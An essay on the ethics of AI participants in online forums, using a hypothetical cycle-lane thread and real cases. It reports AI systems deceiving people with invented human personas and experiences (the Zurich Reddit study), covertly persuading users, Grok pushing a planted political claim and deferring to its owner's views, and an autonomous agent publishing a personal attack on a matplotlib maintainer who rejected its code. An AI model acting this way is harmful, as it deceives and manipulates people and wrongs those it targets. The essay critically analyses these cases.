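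One objection to all these rules is that they are stricter on experiments than on ordinary business decisions. On the blog of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Michelle Meyer argued that it is sometimes more ethical to test a practice on some people without consent than to impose it on everyone untested. Her argument would be a good defence of Reddit if it planned to put AI summaries on every thread and tried them on half first. It does not justify the Zurich team's experiment, because CMV had already banned the practice they were testing. A bigger limitation is that the rules cover only research. *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* notes that a company's work to improve its own products falls outside the definition of research. A cycling group that wants its lane is not doing research either, so the case against its hidden accounts has to be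 based on the forum's terms and the residents' trust.

### The Zurich study and the 2026 field experiment

Researchers can also study hidden persuasion with volunteers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

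| | Zurich study | Field experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Public forum with bystanders | Private chats |
| Did people know they were in a study? | No | Yes |
| Did they know they were talking to an AI? | No | Yes |
| What they learned about persuasion beforehand | Nothing | That they might see persuasive information |
| False human identities | Yes | No |
| Ethics review | The committee advised following the forum's rules | Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt |
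| What they learned afterwards | A general announcement by moderators | The ethics statement mentions no debriefing |

Participants in the field experiment gave consent at the start of the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, how much it paid, how to get started, and that there was a "possibility of exposure to persuasive information". The list didn't mention the topic or the chatbot's aim. A participant could easily have expected persuasive articles in a survey rather than an assistant that argued with them while they planned their finances.

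The boards' decision does not settle whether this was enough. "Exempt" means that a study falls into a category to which most requirements of the US rules do not apply, and the ethics statement does not name the category that the boards used. One such category covers brief, harmless behavioural interventions with adults. If a study in it involves deception, participants must agree in advance to being unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purpose. By that standard, the warning about persuasive information was close to adequate but rather vague.

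The field experiment still respected consent far more than the Zurich study did. Its participants chose to enrol, knew that they were using an AI and exposed nobody else to it, and the researchers broke no community's rules. They also set up alerts for sensitive conversations. The lack of a reported debriefing is harder to defend, since a short message after the last survey would have taken very little effort. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the chatbot gave some participants a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health. Eight weeks later they were still slightly less likely than the others to agree that scientists consider it harmful, although the difference was no longer statistically clear by the final survey.

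The design also weakens, but only partly, the Zurich team's claim that they had to work without consent. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew they were in a study and might have been on their guard. A version for groups would need a forum in which every member had volunteered, because one member cannot consent for the others who read the discussion.

### Objections to requiring consent

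Forum members never agreed to be deceived, whether by people or by AI. Forums already admit people who invent experiences and argue for things they don't believe, but their presence gave the Zurich researchers no permission to add more deception, even if the researchers' share of the forum's posts was negligible, as they said. Forums do let people hide their names behind pseudonyms, but an invented assault is different because it is a false claim that others rely on. Objecting to AI may still seem arbitrary when human deceivers are so common, and the lack of agreement answers that concern better than two other replies. In mssv's *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality*, the writer Adrian Hon grants that trolls and propagandists are common on Reddit, but argues that AI makes their work far cheaper. Alpert and Adams add that people can ask a human what they want and judge their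 motives, though a practised liar will lie again.

It is also doubtful that moderators represent members. Nobody elected CMV's moderators, who decide by consensus among themselves and waited 40 days before telling the forum about the experiment. MacGregor says that most of the reaction was outrage at the researchers, but some members questioned the delay and the moderators' demands. The biggest complaint was that the moderators had kept the researchers' names secret, which he defends because he had to remove a death threat. The doubt about whether moderators represent members matters more when they admit an AI project than when they refuse one, because only admitting one changes the terms on which members joined. Moderators therefore need better evidence that members agree before admitting a project, such as advance notice and a vote, though even a vote would mostly reflect the most active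 members.

A ban can also exclude people who need help with writing. A resident who recently moved from Poland might use a language model to put her objection to the cycle lane into English, and a man whose disability makes typing slow might ask one to expand his notes. Both decide what to say and can answer questions about it, so they are taking part in the discussion themselves and using the AI as a tool. A forum can allow help with wording and ban accounts that leave the AI to choose the claims. Some cases will fall in between, such as someone who asks for "a good reply" and posts it unread. Moderators who judge by style may also suspect the people who need the help. Asking everyone to disclose AI assistance is simpler, but it can force people to reveal a disability or poor English, and readers may then take them less seriously.

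The most practical difficulty is enforcement. MacGregor doubts that the moderators would have had time to find 1,700 comments spread over four months, and Alpert and Adams note that everyday users have no widely available tool for detecting AI. A ban might therefore keep out a cycling group that would have labelled its AI, but not someone running five false residents. It could even help that person, if residents trust what they read because they know that AI is banned. A ban still constrains universities and companies, which have reputations to lose, and CMV's rule gave its moderators a clear ground for complaint. To stop anyone else, a forum has to check who its members are. MacGregor warns that the more a forum does to secure itself, the fewer people can get in. Hon expects people to move to group chats and smaller forums, where they can get to know each other over time or meet in person.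 Those groups can enforce their rules on AI more easily, but a resident who just wants to ask about the cycle lane may never find them.

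## The view that openness about being a machine is enough

On this view, an AI participant may join a discussion without anyone's approval, as long as everyone in it can see it is a machine. Residents who don't want to hear from it can scroll past, and the others can decide how seriously to take it. Like Dennett's argument against counterfeit people, the view rules out only versions (a) and (d) of the cycle-lane thread.

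### The case for a label instead of a ban

Readers can't decide whether to make allowances for an AI if they don't know it is there. Labeling it lets them decide, with almost no burden on the operator. Labels also work in places where nobody could consent on behalf of the group. Members of a town forum can vote on whether to allow an AI, but X has no membership that could meet and agree on whether Grok should answer questions there.

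A ban on AI would also exclude useful contributions. Suppose the AI in version (c) suggests moving deliveries to before 9 a.m., which would free some of the space the shopkeepers are worried about. If no resident had thought of this, a ban would have left the town worse informed.

X users would lose a lot if Grok stopped checking posts. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Only 3.3 percent displayed a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that did. X's rules also hide any note confirming that a post is accurate, including all 2,981 that volunteers wrote on these posts. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the posts to be true, so without it many people who doubted a true post would have had no answer.

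Grok's answers are fairly good, though far from perfect. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compares them with the judgments of professional fact-checkers. In the updated figures that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9 percent of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3 percent.

A machine can also say things that people get attacked for saying. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections of false claims that people made directly with 50 made through Grok. Within 24 hours, 72 percent of the direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, and none of the Grok corrections had. Users chose whether to bring in Grok, so those who corrected others directly may have been blunter or picked angrier opponents. Even so, the gap is wide enough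 to suggest that some people would stay silent if they couldn't make the correction through a machine.

### Why it matters that the speaker is a machine

If Helen were real, her story would be evidence about the high street because she would have been there. A language model can repeat what cyclists have written about vans, but it has never ridden a bicycle. A reader who knows this can treat its account of an accident as second-hand at best.

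People also risk their reputations when they mislead their neighbours. A resident who invents a traffic figure may have to defend it at the next council meeting, and others will trust them less. An AI account has no reputation outside the forum, and its operator can replace it in minutes.

The speaker's stake in the outcome also matters, and it can make listeners trust the speaker more or less. If a shopkeeper supports the lane even though it will remove the parking outside her shop, her neighbours have a strong reason to listen, because she will be worse off if she is wrong. If she opposes it, they may suspect self-interest. An AI isn't affected by the loss of parking, so its support doesn't give them this kind of information.

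Finally, readers need to know whether different accounts reached their judgements independently. Ten accounts running on one model mostly repeat a single judgement, and even accounts running on different models may share mistakes, because developers trained those models on much of the same text.

### Five things an operator could disclose

People can answer only some of these questions from an "AI" label. They can answer more with fuller disclosure, especially if it also covers any use of personal data, and each item disclosed corrects a different false belief.

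| Disclosure | False belief that it corrects in the cycle-lane thread |
|---|---|
| Machine status | In (a), that a nurse is describing her own accident. In (d), that five neighbours have spoken. |
| Operator | In (b), that the council or the forum supplied the AI. |
| Aim | In (b), that the AI weighed both sides and came out in favour of the lane. |
| Use of personal data | In a variant of (b), that a reply about the school run is a general point, when the AI has read the parent's old posts. |
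| Accounts acting together | In (d), that five separate AI systems reached the same conclusion. |

If all five accounts in version (d) were labelled as machines, residents would still be shown a synthetic consensus. They would also need to know that the cycling group runs all five and has told them to agree.

Disclosing who operates an AI also doesn't reliably reveal the operator's aim. The cycling group runs the AI in version (c) as well, but has asked it for arguments from all sides. Residents who saw only the group's name would probably suspect a bias that isn't there. Conversely, they can miss a bias in an AI that seems neutral because it only summarises. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs warns in the Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) that AI tools can manipulate a deliberation by misrepresenting people's perspectives in a summary. A shopkeeper is more likely to notice that a summary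 omits her objection if she knows who gave the AI its instructions and what they were.

### Grok as a public participant

Grok is the most visible test of this view, because its users know it is an AI run by xAI. In the sample Bobek and colleagues studied, users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8 percent of requests and brought it into a debate in another 12.5 percent, with questions such as "Who is right?". Politics was the most common topic, at 38 percent. However, most users were only trying Grok out, since 76.8 percent used it just once.

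Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. They conclude that users frequently treat it as an authoritative judge of political disputes. For example, one user asked which of three Nigerian politicians to vote for, judging only by competence and credibility, and Grok chose Peter Obi. They base this conclusion on the topics of the threads and a reading of examples, so the 12.5 percent from Bobek and colleagues is a better guide to how often this happens. However, that category also includes questions about football.

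Migliarini and colleagues also found that Grok's posts drew 37.5 percent fewer replies than human posts in the same conversation. Its answers may have resolved the question, or people may have seen little point in arguing with software. If people saw little point in arguing, that may also explain the lack of personal attacks in Caramancion's sample, but it also means that fewer people challenge Grok's claims.

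On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Grok then began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a reply about attacks on white farmers. Grok's answers made nearly identical points each time, so she concluded that someone had written the answer into its instructions. According to SpaceDaily, Grok replied to one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

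Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It said an employee had bypassed its review process but did not name the employee (Neowin, 2025). The company promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In February, it had also blamed an employee for instructing Grok to censor criticism of Donald Trump and of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Musk had repeatedly promoted the genocide claim, which invited suspicion but is not evidence that he ordered the change.

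Throughout the episode, people on X knew that Grok was a machine and which company ran it, but not that its instructions had changed overnight or whether the new aim came from the company or from one employee. People can't tell from a machine label who controls the machine, and in this case knowing the operator's name wasn't enough either.

Publishing the instructions should help, but only if the published version is the one in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. He recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt.

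Some of a model's leanings may not come from its written instructions. That same month, xAI admitted that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject. By xAI's account, which Willison quotes, the model had reasoned that it should align itself with its maker. More recently, a test by Convovo forced AI models to choose between candidates in US election races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok chose Republicans in 92 percent of the tests and OpenAI's GPT chose Democrats in 97 percent. A forced choice exaggerates the bias a user would meet in an ordinary thread. But Renault and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem on X, where Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on 13.6 percent of the posts they both rated. An operator could honestly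 disclose its aim and still leave out a bias that it never intended and may not know about.

People noticed the May episode quickly because the replies were absurd. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could instead steer people by giving some sources slightly more emphasis than others. Readers of a single thread would have almost no chance of noticing this. Outside researchers might notice if they asked the model the same questions every week and looked for sudden changes in its answers.

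### Who answers for an agent that acts alone

Naming the operator matters most when an AI participant does something that nobody specifically told it to do. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, then researched Shambaugh and published a long post attacking him. According to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), it linked to the post from the rejected proposal and accused Shambaugh of prejudice. It later published an apology.

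The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement, which described the project as a "social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and when it reported comments from other people, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. After the attack, the operator advised it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

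Some people doubt that the agent acted alone. One reader of *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

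The operator should answer for the post in all of these cases. If they ordered it, they used the agent to attack Shambaugh. If they didn't, they still gave the agent a place to publish, told it not to check with them and could have switched it off at any time. They may not have foreseen an attack on this particular volunteer, but anyone who lets a program publish unread posts about its dealings with real people can expect it to wrong one of them eventually. Once the agent had reported the angry reaction, the operator could no longer plead ignorance. Whether the agent acted alone affects how much blame the operator deserves and whether the fault was malice or carelessness, but the operator is responsible either way, whereas blaming the software would leave Shambaugh with nobody to hold responsible.

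The companies that supply the models also bear some responsibility. Shambaugh found only a fairly tame file in plain English, with no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. A model that turns such a file into a personal attack has a fault that its developer should fix. However, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so only the operator could see everything the agent was doing.

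Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI, but this didn't help him much because he needed someone who could take the post down and stop the agent. Similarly, if a labelled AI in the town forum accused a shopkeeper of inventing her sales figures, she would need a person to complain to. Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, so the forum could hold the operator's name without publishing it, as long as someone there can reach the operator quickly and suspend the account in the meantime.

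### Unfair discounting and AI-drafted posts

A label may lead people to dismiss a sound argument. If the AI in version (b) links to a genuine survey showing that most shoppers arrive on foot, the survey is no less genuine because a machine found it. Renault and colleagues saw signs of such prejudice in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. When they named the model, reactions to Grok's fact-checks divided along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

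Part of the discount is reasonable, however. Residents can check the survey, but they can't easily check what the AI left out. An AI instructed to argue for the lane could post twenty accurate facts in its favour without mentioning the shopkeepers' losses, so a sensible reader will believe the survey and still look for evidence on the other side. Rejecting the survey unread would be unfair, but an operator who hides the label to prevent that is deciding for readers that the source doesn't matter, and an operator with bad arguments would make the same decision. The operator would do better to keep the label and make each claim easy to check. The discount may also be smaller than operators fear, since Bobek and colleagues cite research in which knowing that AI had written a fact-check did not necessarily make it less persuasive.

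It is harder to say what people should disclose when they use AI to draft their own views. PC Gamer notes that matplotlib's volunteers receive both contributions that people have copied from an AI and contributions that agents submit by themselves. If a resident agrees with an AI's draft and posts it under her own name, most of the reasons to label it don't apply, as long as any experience she describes is her own.

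Readers can still overestimate how many independent judgements a forum contains. If thirty residents separately ask the same model what to think about the lane and post its answer, all thirty are real people, but their posts may contain only one line of reasoning. Labelling individual posts would not fully solve this. But if the cycling group gives its supporters a tool that writes their posts for them, it should say so in the thread. Residents would then know that the supporters are real and that the group supplied their arguments.

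## The view that honest reasons are what matters

An AI participant can also be judged only by the reasons it gives people. On this view, it may change a group's beliefs as long as those reasons are true, relevant and ones people can assess for themselves, and it makes no difference who or what supplies them. Suppose an AI account in the town forum links to a genuine survey of shoppers on the high street and summarises it accurately. It says nothing about itself, and nobody knows it is an AI. A resident who insists on consent or a label will object, but one who cares only about honest reasons has little to complain about, since the survey would be just as good if a neighbour had found it. The second resident would object to a labelled AI that misquoted the survey, even if the forum had voted to admit it.

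This view is appealing because someone who offers a reason leaves the listener free to find a flaw in it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a discussion in which "no force except that of the better argument" counts. It also cites the standard position in medical ethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason.

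### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, define two ways an AI's output can change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making.

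They also separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even when it leads them to a good decision. Rational persuasion doesn't harm autonomy, but it can still end badly. For example, someone might follow sound advice to cook a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. The honest-reasons view concerns only the process, so an AI that argued honestly for the lane has not wronged anyone if the town builds it and regrets it.

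The audience must also be able to follow the argument. If a speaker uses technical terms that the listener can't understand, El-Sayed and colleagues regard this as manipulation masked as rational persuasion. This is a problem in a forum, where a traffic engineer and a teenager read the same post. A dense paragraph on junction capacity may be a fair argument to the engineer but only a show of authority to the teenager, so an AI that addresses the whole town should state its main reason in plain words.

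Rational and manipulative persuasion often occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. It therefore makes more sense to judge each of an AI participant's appeals separately than to call the participant as a whole rational or manipulative.

### Four tests for manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Four of their answers can serve as tests, though each faces a serious counterexample.

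One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, so an influence is manipulative if it works without the person thinking it over. The usual example is a subliminal message that makes people want a Coke. Robert Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) that such messages probably don't work as people imagine, and that a test this strict misses most ordinary manipulation. It would not count Helen's story as manipulation, because residents consciously weigh it. A looser test that counts every non-rational influence would include too much, such as a smart suit at a job interview and perhaps a real nurse's moving account of a real accident. One reply is to treat fitting emotions as part of reason, so that fear of a real danger is acceptable. But then someone has to say which emotions are fitting, which is close to the original question.

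Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, had already proposed that manipulation leads people astray. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Helen does this twice, since residents come to believe in an accident that never happened and then fear the street because of it. Noggle also counts as manipulation tricks that use only true statements, such as flooding people with irrelevant facts or leaving out important ones. His example is a charity that doesn't mention how much of its income goes on overheads.

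This test has trouble accounting for pressure. Nagging seems manipulative, yet it can work on someone who has no false belief or misplaced emotion. If the labelled AI in version (b) answered every objection within seconds for a week, a shopkeeper might stop objecting just to get some peace. Noggle outlines a more recent reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that people who give in to such pressure act against their own better judgement, and that this is a mistake too. His reply fits a teenager who accepts a cigarette to please friends better than it fits the shopkeeper, who may be right that arguing with a tireless machine is a waste of her time.

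Supporters of the trickery test also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle (1996) asks whether the influencer regards the belief or emotion as faulty, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls this type of theory "influencer-centered". Other supporters ask whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty. If the cycling group posted a false accident figure that it sincerely believed, it would pass Noggle's version of the test but fail the other.

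Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily find out about it. One weakness they mention is the tendency to follow the crowd, which the five accounts in version (d) secretly exploit.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that some manipulation is open. He borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can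 take it into account like any other.

Klenk answers that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If one resident saw through Helen and his neighbour didn't, the same post would have manipulated only the neighbour. He also fears that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining the manipulators. A simple fix is to distinguish attempted from successful manipulation. Helen's operator tried to manipulate both residents and should be held responsible for both attempts. Janice's father is still a problem for the theory because he never tried to hide anything.

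Klenk's own test depends on the manipulator's attitude. Someone aims to manipulate a person if two things are true:

- They want the person to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring this about.
- They disregard whether the method reveals to the person any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk originally called this attitude "carelessness". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now prefers "indifference" because the older word suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. The test applies well to AI. If an operator has a model draft many replies and posts the one most likely to persuade people, the operator is treating reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", a phrase of Claudia Mills's quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The chosen reply may contain a good argument, but the operator would have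 posted a bad one just as readily.

The indifference test is very broad. Parents of small children often choose whatever gets the child to behave, without trying to show the child a reason, and under the test this counts as manipulation. Klenk accepts that result. He thinks manipulation is often permissible, and treats whether an act is manipulative as a separate question from whether it is wrong. The test is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers only reasons in favour of what the manipulator wants. An AI that carefully picks genuine reasons for the lane passes, even if it never mentions the shopkeepers' losses.

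The four tests give these answers when someone asks whether the AI in each version of the cycle-lane thread is manipulating residents:

| Test | (a) Helen | (b) Labelled advocate | (c) Labelled, all sides | (d) Five false residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | No, residents think about her story | No | No | No, residents notice the agreement and weigh it |
| Trickery | Yes, false belief and misplaced fear | If it leaves out facts that matter | No | Yes, false belief about what neighbours think |
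| Hidden influence | Yes | If the group conceals its aim and exploits a weakness | No | Yes |
| Indifference | Yes, if the group chose the story because stories work | If the group told it to say whatever works | No | Yes, if the group wants numbers to do the work of reasons |

The labelled advocate in version (b) is the hardest to classify because the answer depends on its instructions and on what it leaves out. According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes people can skip the definition, identify the specific feature that prompted the accusation, and ask whether that feature is a problem. For an AI that says only true things, the feature is likely to be which facts it chooses or how many it presents. Whether either is a problem depends on how it affects people's ability to judge for themselves.

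### Relying on what others say

Epistemic autonomy is close to what Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, calls epistemic agency, which is people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. He stresses that nobody exercises it alone. People know their date of birth only because somebody told them, and a resident who has never counted traffic can learn how busy the high street is from someone who has. Autonomy therefore cannot require people to work everything out unaided.

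Philosophers have long disagreed about why it is reasonable to believe what others say. David Hume thought experience justifies it, because people have found that testimony usually matches the facts. Thomas Reid thought people may trust each other without such evidence, unless they have reason for doubt, because people are naturally inclined to tell the truth. On either account, a resident who trusts a good source, and would stop if it proved unreliable, is using her own judgement.

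Reid's view doesn't fit an AI participant, because a model whose operator has told it to win support has no natural inclination towards truth that people can rely on. Hume's view still works, but the track record has to be the machine's own, and a user account that joined the forum last week has none. Coeckelbergh discusses the philosopher Ori Freiman's proposal to call beliefs that come from conversational AI "technology-based". These beliefs differ from those based on testimony because the source isn't human, and from those based on an instrument because the content arrives in ordinary language. A resident who thinks of the AI in this way will ask how reliable it is on local traffic, and won't be swayed by how confident or friendly it sounds.

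Coeckelbergh's main example is Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior. She is free to change her mind, but AI can make this harder in three ways. A manipulator may target her with propaganda. She may hear only voices that agree with her. Or she may keep seeing statistics that link skin colour to success, without any explanation of the cause. Nobody has to intend the effect in the last two cases, and the statistics might all be correct.

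### How true statements can weaken judgement

Depending on a source becomes a problem when nobody can check it. Patients depend on doctors, but they can ask for a second opinion, and a doctor who is often wrong may lose her licence. If an AI says only that "studies show" cycle lanes are good for trade, residents can't find the studies, so they have to accept or reject the claim without checking it. In a forum it is often enough for one person to be able to check, because she will post what she finds. But she needs an independent source, and asking the same model again in a private chat will tell her very little.

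One-sided selection is harder to notice. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on the lane, five for it and five against, and the AI posts only the five in favour. A resident checks each one, finds it true, weighs them all correctly and concludes that the lane is clearly a good idea, although the full evidence is evenly balanced. The operator has effectively chosen her conclusion, even though she made no error in reasoning.

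Lawyers and campaigners argue one-sidedly all the time, and few people think they wrong anyone. In court this is fairly safe because the other side has an advocate too, and everyone knows which side each advocate represents. The AI in version (b) is similarly harmless if residents know it works for the cycling group and the shopkeepers have the time and means to answer. Residents can assess a single survey posted by the unlabelled account without knowing who is behind it. But if the account goes on to post twenty facts, all in favour of the lane, they need to know who chose them. Someone who cares only about honest reasons therefore has to require disclosure in some cases, because readers can't inspect what a speaker has left out.

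A single fact can also mislead. Streets with cycle lanes might have busier shops only because councils tend to build lanes on busy streets. An AI that has this explanation but leaves it out gives residents a reason that is weaker than it appears.

The number of claims also matters. Noggle was concerned about floods of irrelevant facts, but relevant ones can have the same effect. If it takes five minutes to check a claim, a resident with a free hour can check 12. If an AI posts 60 claims that evening, she must ignore the other 48 or take them on trust, and persuasive AI does get facts wrong. Residents can share the checking if enough of them are willing, but an operator who wants people to judge the case would have the AI post its best two or three points and wait for replies.

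### What honesty requires of a machine

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) would expect a "broadly truthful" system not to lie or use true statements to mislead, to be clear and informative, and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They want AI to meet all these demands but think the demands are too vague to enforce. They therefore propose starting with a narrower rule, that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods".

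A human lie is usually a false statement that the speaker doesn't believe and makes in order to deceive. Since it's unclear whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, Evans and colleagues redefine an AI's lie as a false statement that is strongly optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. The broader category of negligent falsehood covers any statement, whatever the motive, that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

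Meta's chatbot told parents in New York that it had a gifted, disabled child. It probably wasn't pursuing anyone's interests, so the statement was hardly a lie. But the statement was plainly a negligent falsehood, because any capable system should be able to work out that it has no children. The rule settles a case that the ordinary definition of deception leaves unclear.

Someone who applies the rule has to judge whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, which depends partly on how confident it sounded. They also have to judge whether an AI could have known this, given the information this system had, the abilities of AI at the time and the standards of the subject. If the council published a wrong traffic count and the AI repeated it in good faith, the AI was wrong but not negligent. The AI was negligent if it took an accident figure from a study of motorways and applied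 it to the high street.

The rule also covers overconfidence. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so Evans and colleagues would count a flat statement either way as negligent, but would accept a tentative one that mentions the disagreement. The AI in the forum could say that trade held up in most of the towns it found figures for, and that few of them were this small, but it could not say without qualification that the lane will help the shops. AI systems may attach caveats to everything, and readers may then skip them, as they skip terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that hedge less, which would give developers a reason to make their systems accurate enough not to need hedging.

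Inventing experience or credentials breaks the rule, and is easy to avoid. El-Sayed and colleagues place false identities and fake expertise in their highest category of risk, and the invented personas on Reddit included both. But Evans and colleagues allow fiction if the system says clearly that it is fiction. An AI could therefore write, "Imagine a nurse who gives up cycling after a van hits her," or link to a real cyclist's account. Residents would still see why safety matters, without taking the story as evidence that an accident had happened on their street. In a long thread the AI may need to repeat that the story is invented, since people who quote it may drop the word "imagine".

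The narrow rule's main gap is misleading selection. An AI can post only true facts that favour the lane without telling any falsehoods. Evans and colleagues suggest that users respond with follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. A resident might ask whether she would think differently about the lane after a day of her own research. An AI that knows about the shopkeepers' losses would have to admit that she might, tell a clear falsehood or refuse to answer, and a refusal would be suspicious. This could work better in a forum than in a private chat, because one person's question can help everyone who reads the thread. But someone has to think of asking, and readers who leave after the first post will never see the answer. An honest AI should therefore mention the most important fact on the other side without waiting to be asked.

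### Why the standard can be higher than for people

People repeat rumours, exaggerate and tell white lies, and no forum would ban a resident for every careless falsehood. Evans and colleagues give two reasons for expecting AI to be more truthful than people.

The first is that the usual restraints on lying are weaker for AI systems. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish when a machine generated the words. The risk of being shunned as a liar deters people but need not deter an AI. Spreading a lie widely normally takes helpers, any of whom might expose the scheme, but one person can run a thousand AI accounts alone.

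The other reason is that requiring honesty of AI would be less burdensome than requiring it of people. AI may eventually avoid mistakes more reliably than people can, and developers might build systems that won't lie even when their operator tells them to. An operator can also record everything an AI says so that others can check it, but doing this to a person would be intolerable surveillance. And people sometimes need to lie, for instance to protect their privacy, while an AI can usually decline to answer.

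These arguments are fairly convincing for an AI that people can recognise as an AI. But a stricter standard for machines gives dishonest operators a reason to pass them off as human, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. If residents forgive a neighbour's shaky memory but expect a labelled AI to stick to its sources, the cycling group gains by presenting the AI as Helen. Evans and colleagues suggest that enforceable bans on AI posing as human, or certificates that only truthful systems could display, might help. Supporters of honest reasons also have another argument against hidden accounts, because a standard for machines is of little use if people can't tell which speakers it applies to.

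Critics may also ask who decides what is true. A government or company that controlled the standard could use it for censorship or propaganda. Evans and colleagues take this risk seriously, and propose punishing only egregious falsehoods and letting AI say almost anything if it expresses suitable doubt. An AI could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that nearly every scientist disagrees. This protects unpopular opinions but also allows many false claims that are stated tentatively. Burtell and Woodside consider truthful AI, bans, identification and legal remedies as responses to AI persuasion, and conclude that none of them is foolproof. In the town forum, the rule could deal with a false traffic count, but it could not settle whether safety is worth losing 40 parking spaces.

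### Whether a machine can be sincere

A sincere speaker says what they believe. Evans and colleagues call an AI "honest" if it has this property and "truthful" if what it says is true:

- Honest: whenever the system states something, it believes it.
- Truthful: whenever the system states something, it is true.

Evans and colleagues prefer to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because nobody can yet reliably read a model's beliefs, if it has any. A standard of honesty would also permit some falsehoods. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for saying something false, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. A network of AI systems can also produce a falsehood without any identifiable part stating something it disbelieves. Evans and colleagues compare such a network to a company whose spokesperson believes what she says while her colleagues know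 it is untrue. Similarly, the cycling group could give its AI only the studies that favour the lane. The AI would then report sincerely on everything it had seen, but the group would still be misleading the town.

Sincerity matters more in some theories of good argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding would forbid persuaders to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. An AI without feelings would break this rule with every emotional appeal. Read strictly, the rule would also count against version (c), in which the AI sets out the shopkeepers' case and the cyclists' case and may accept neither. That seems too harsh, because the AI is showing residents the arguments and isn't asking anyone to believe them on its word.

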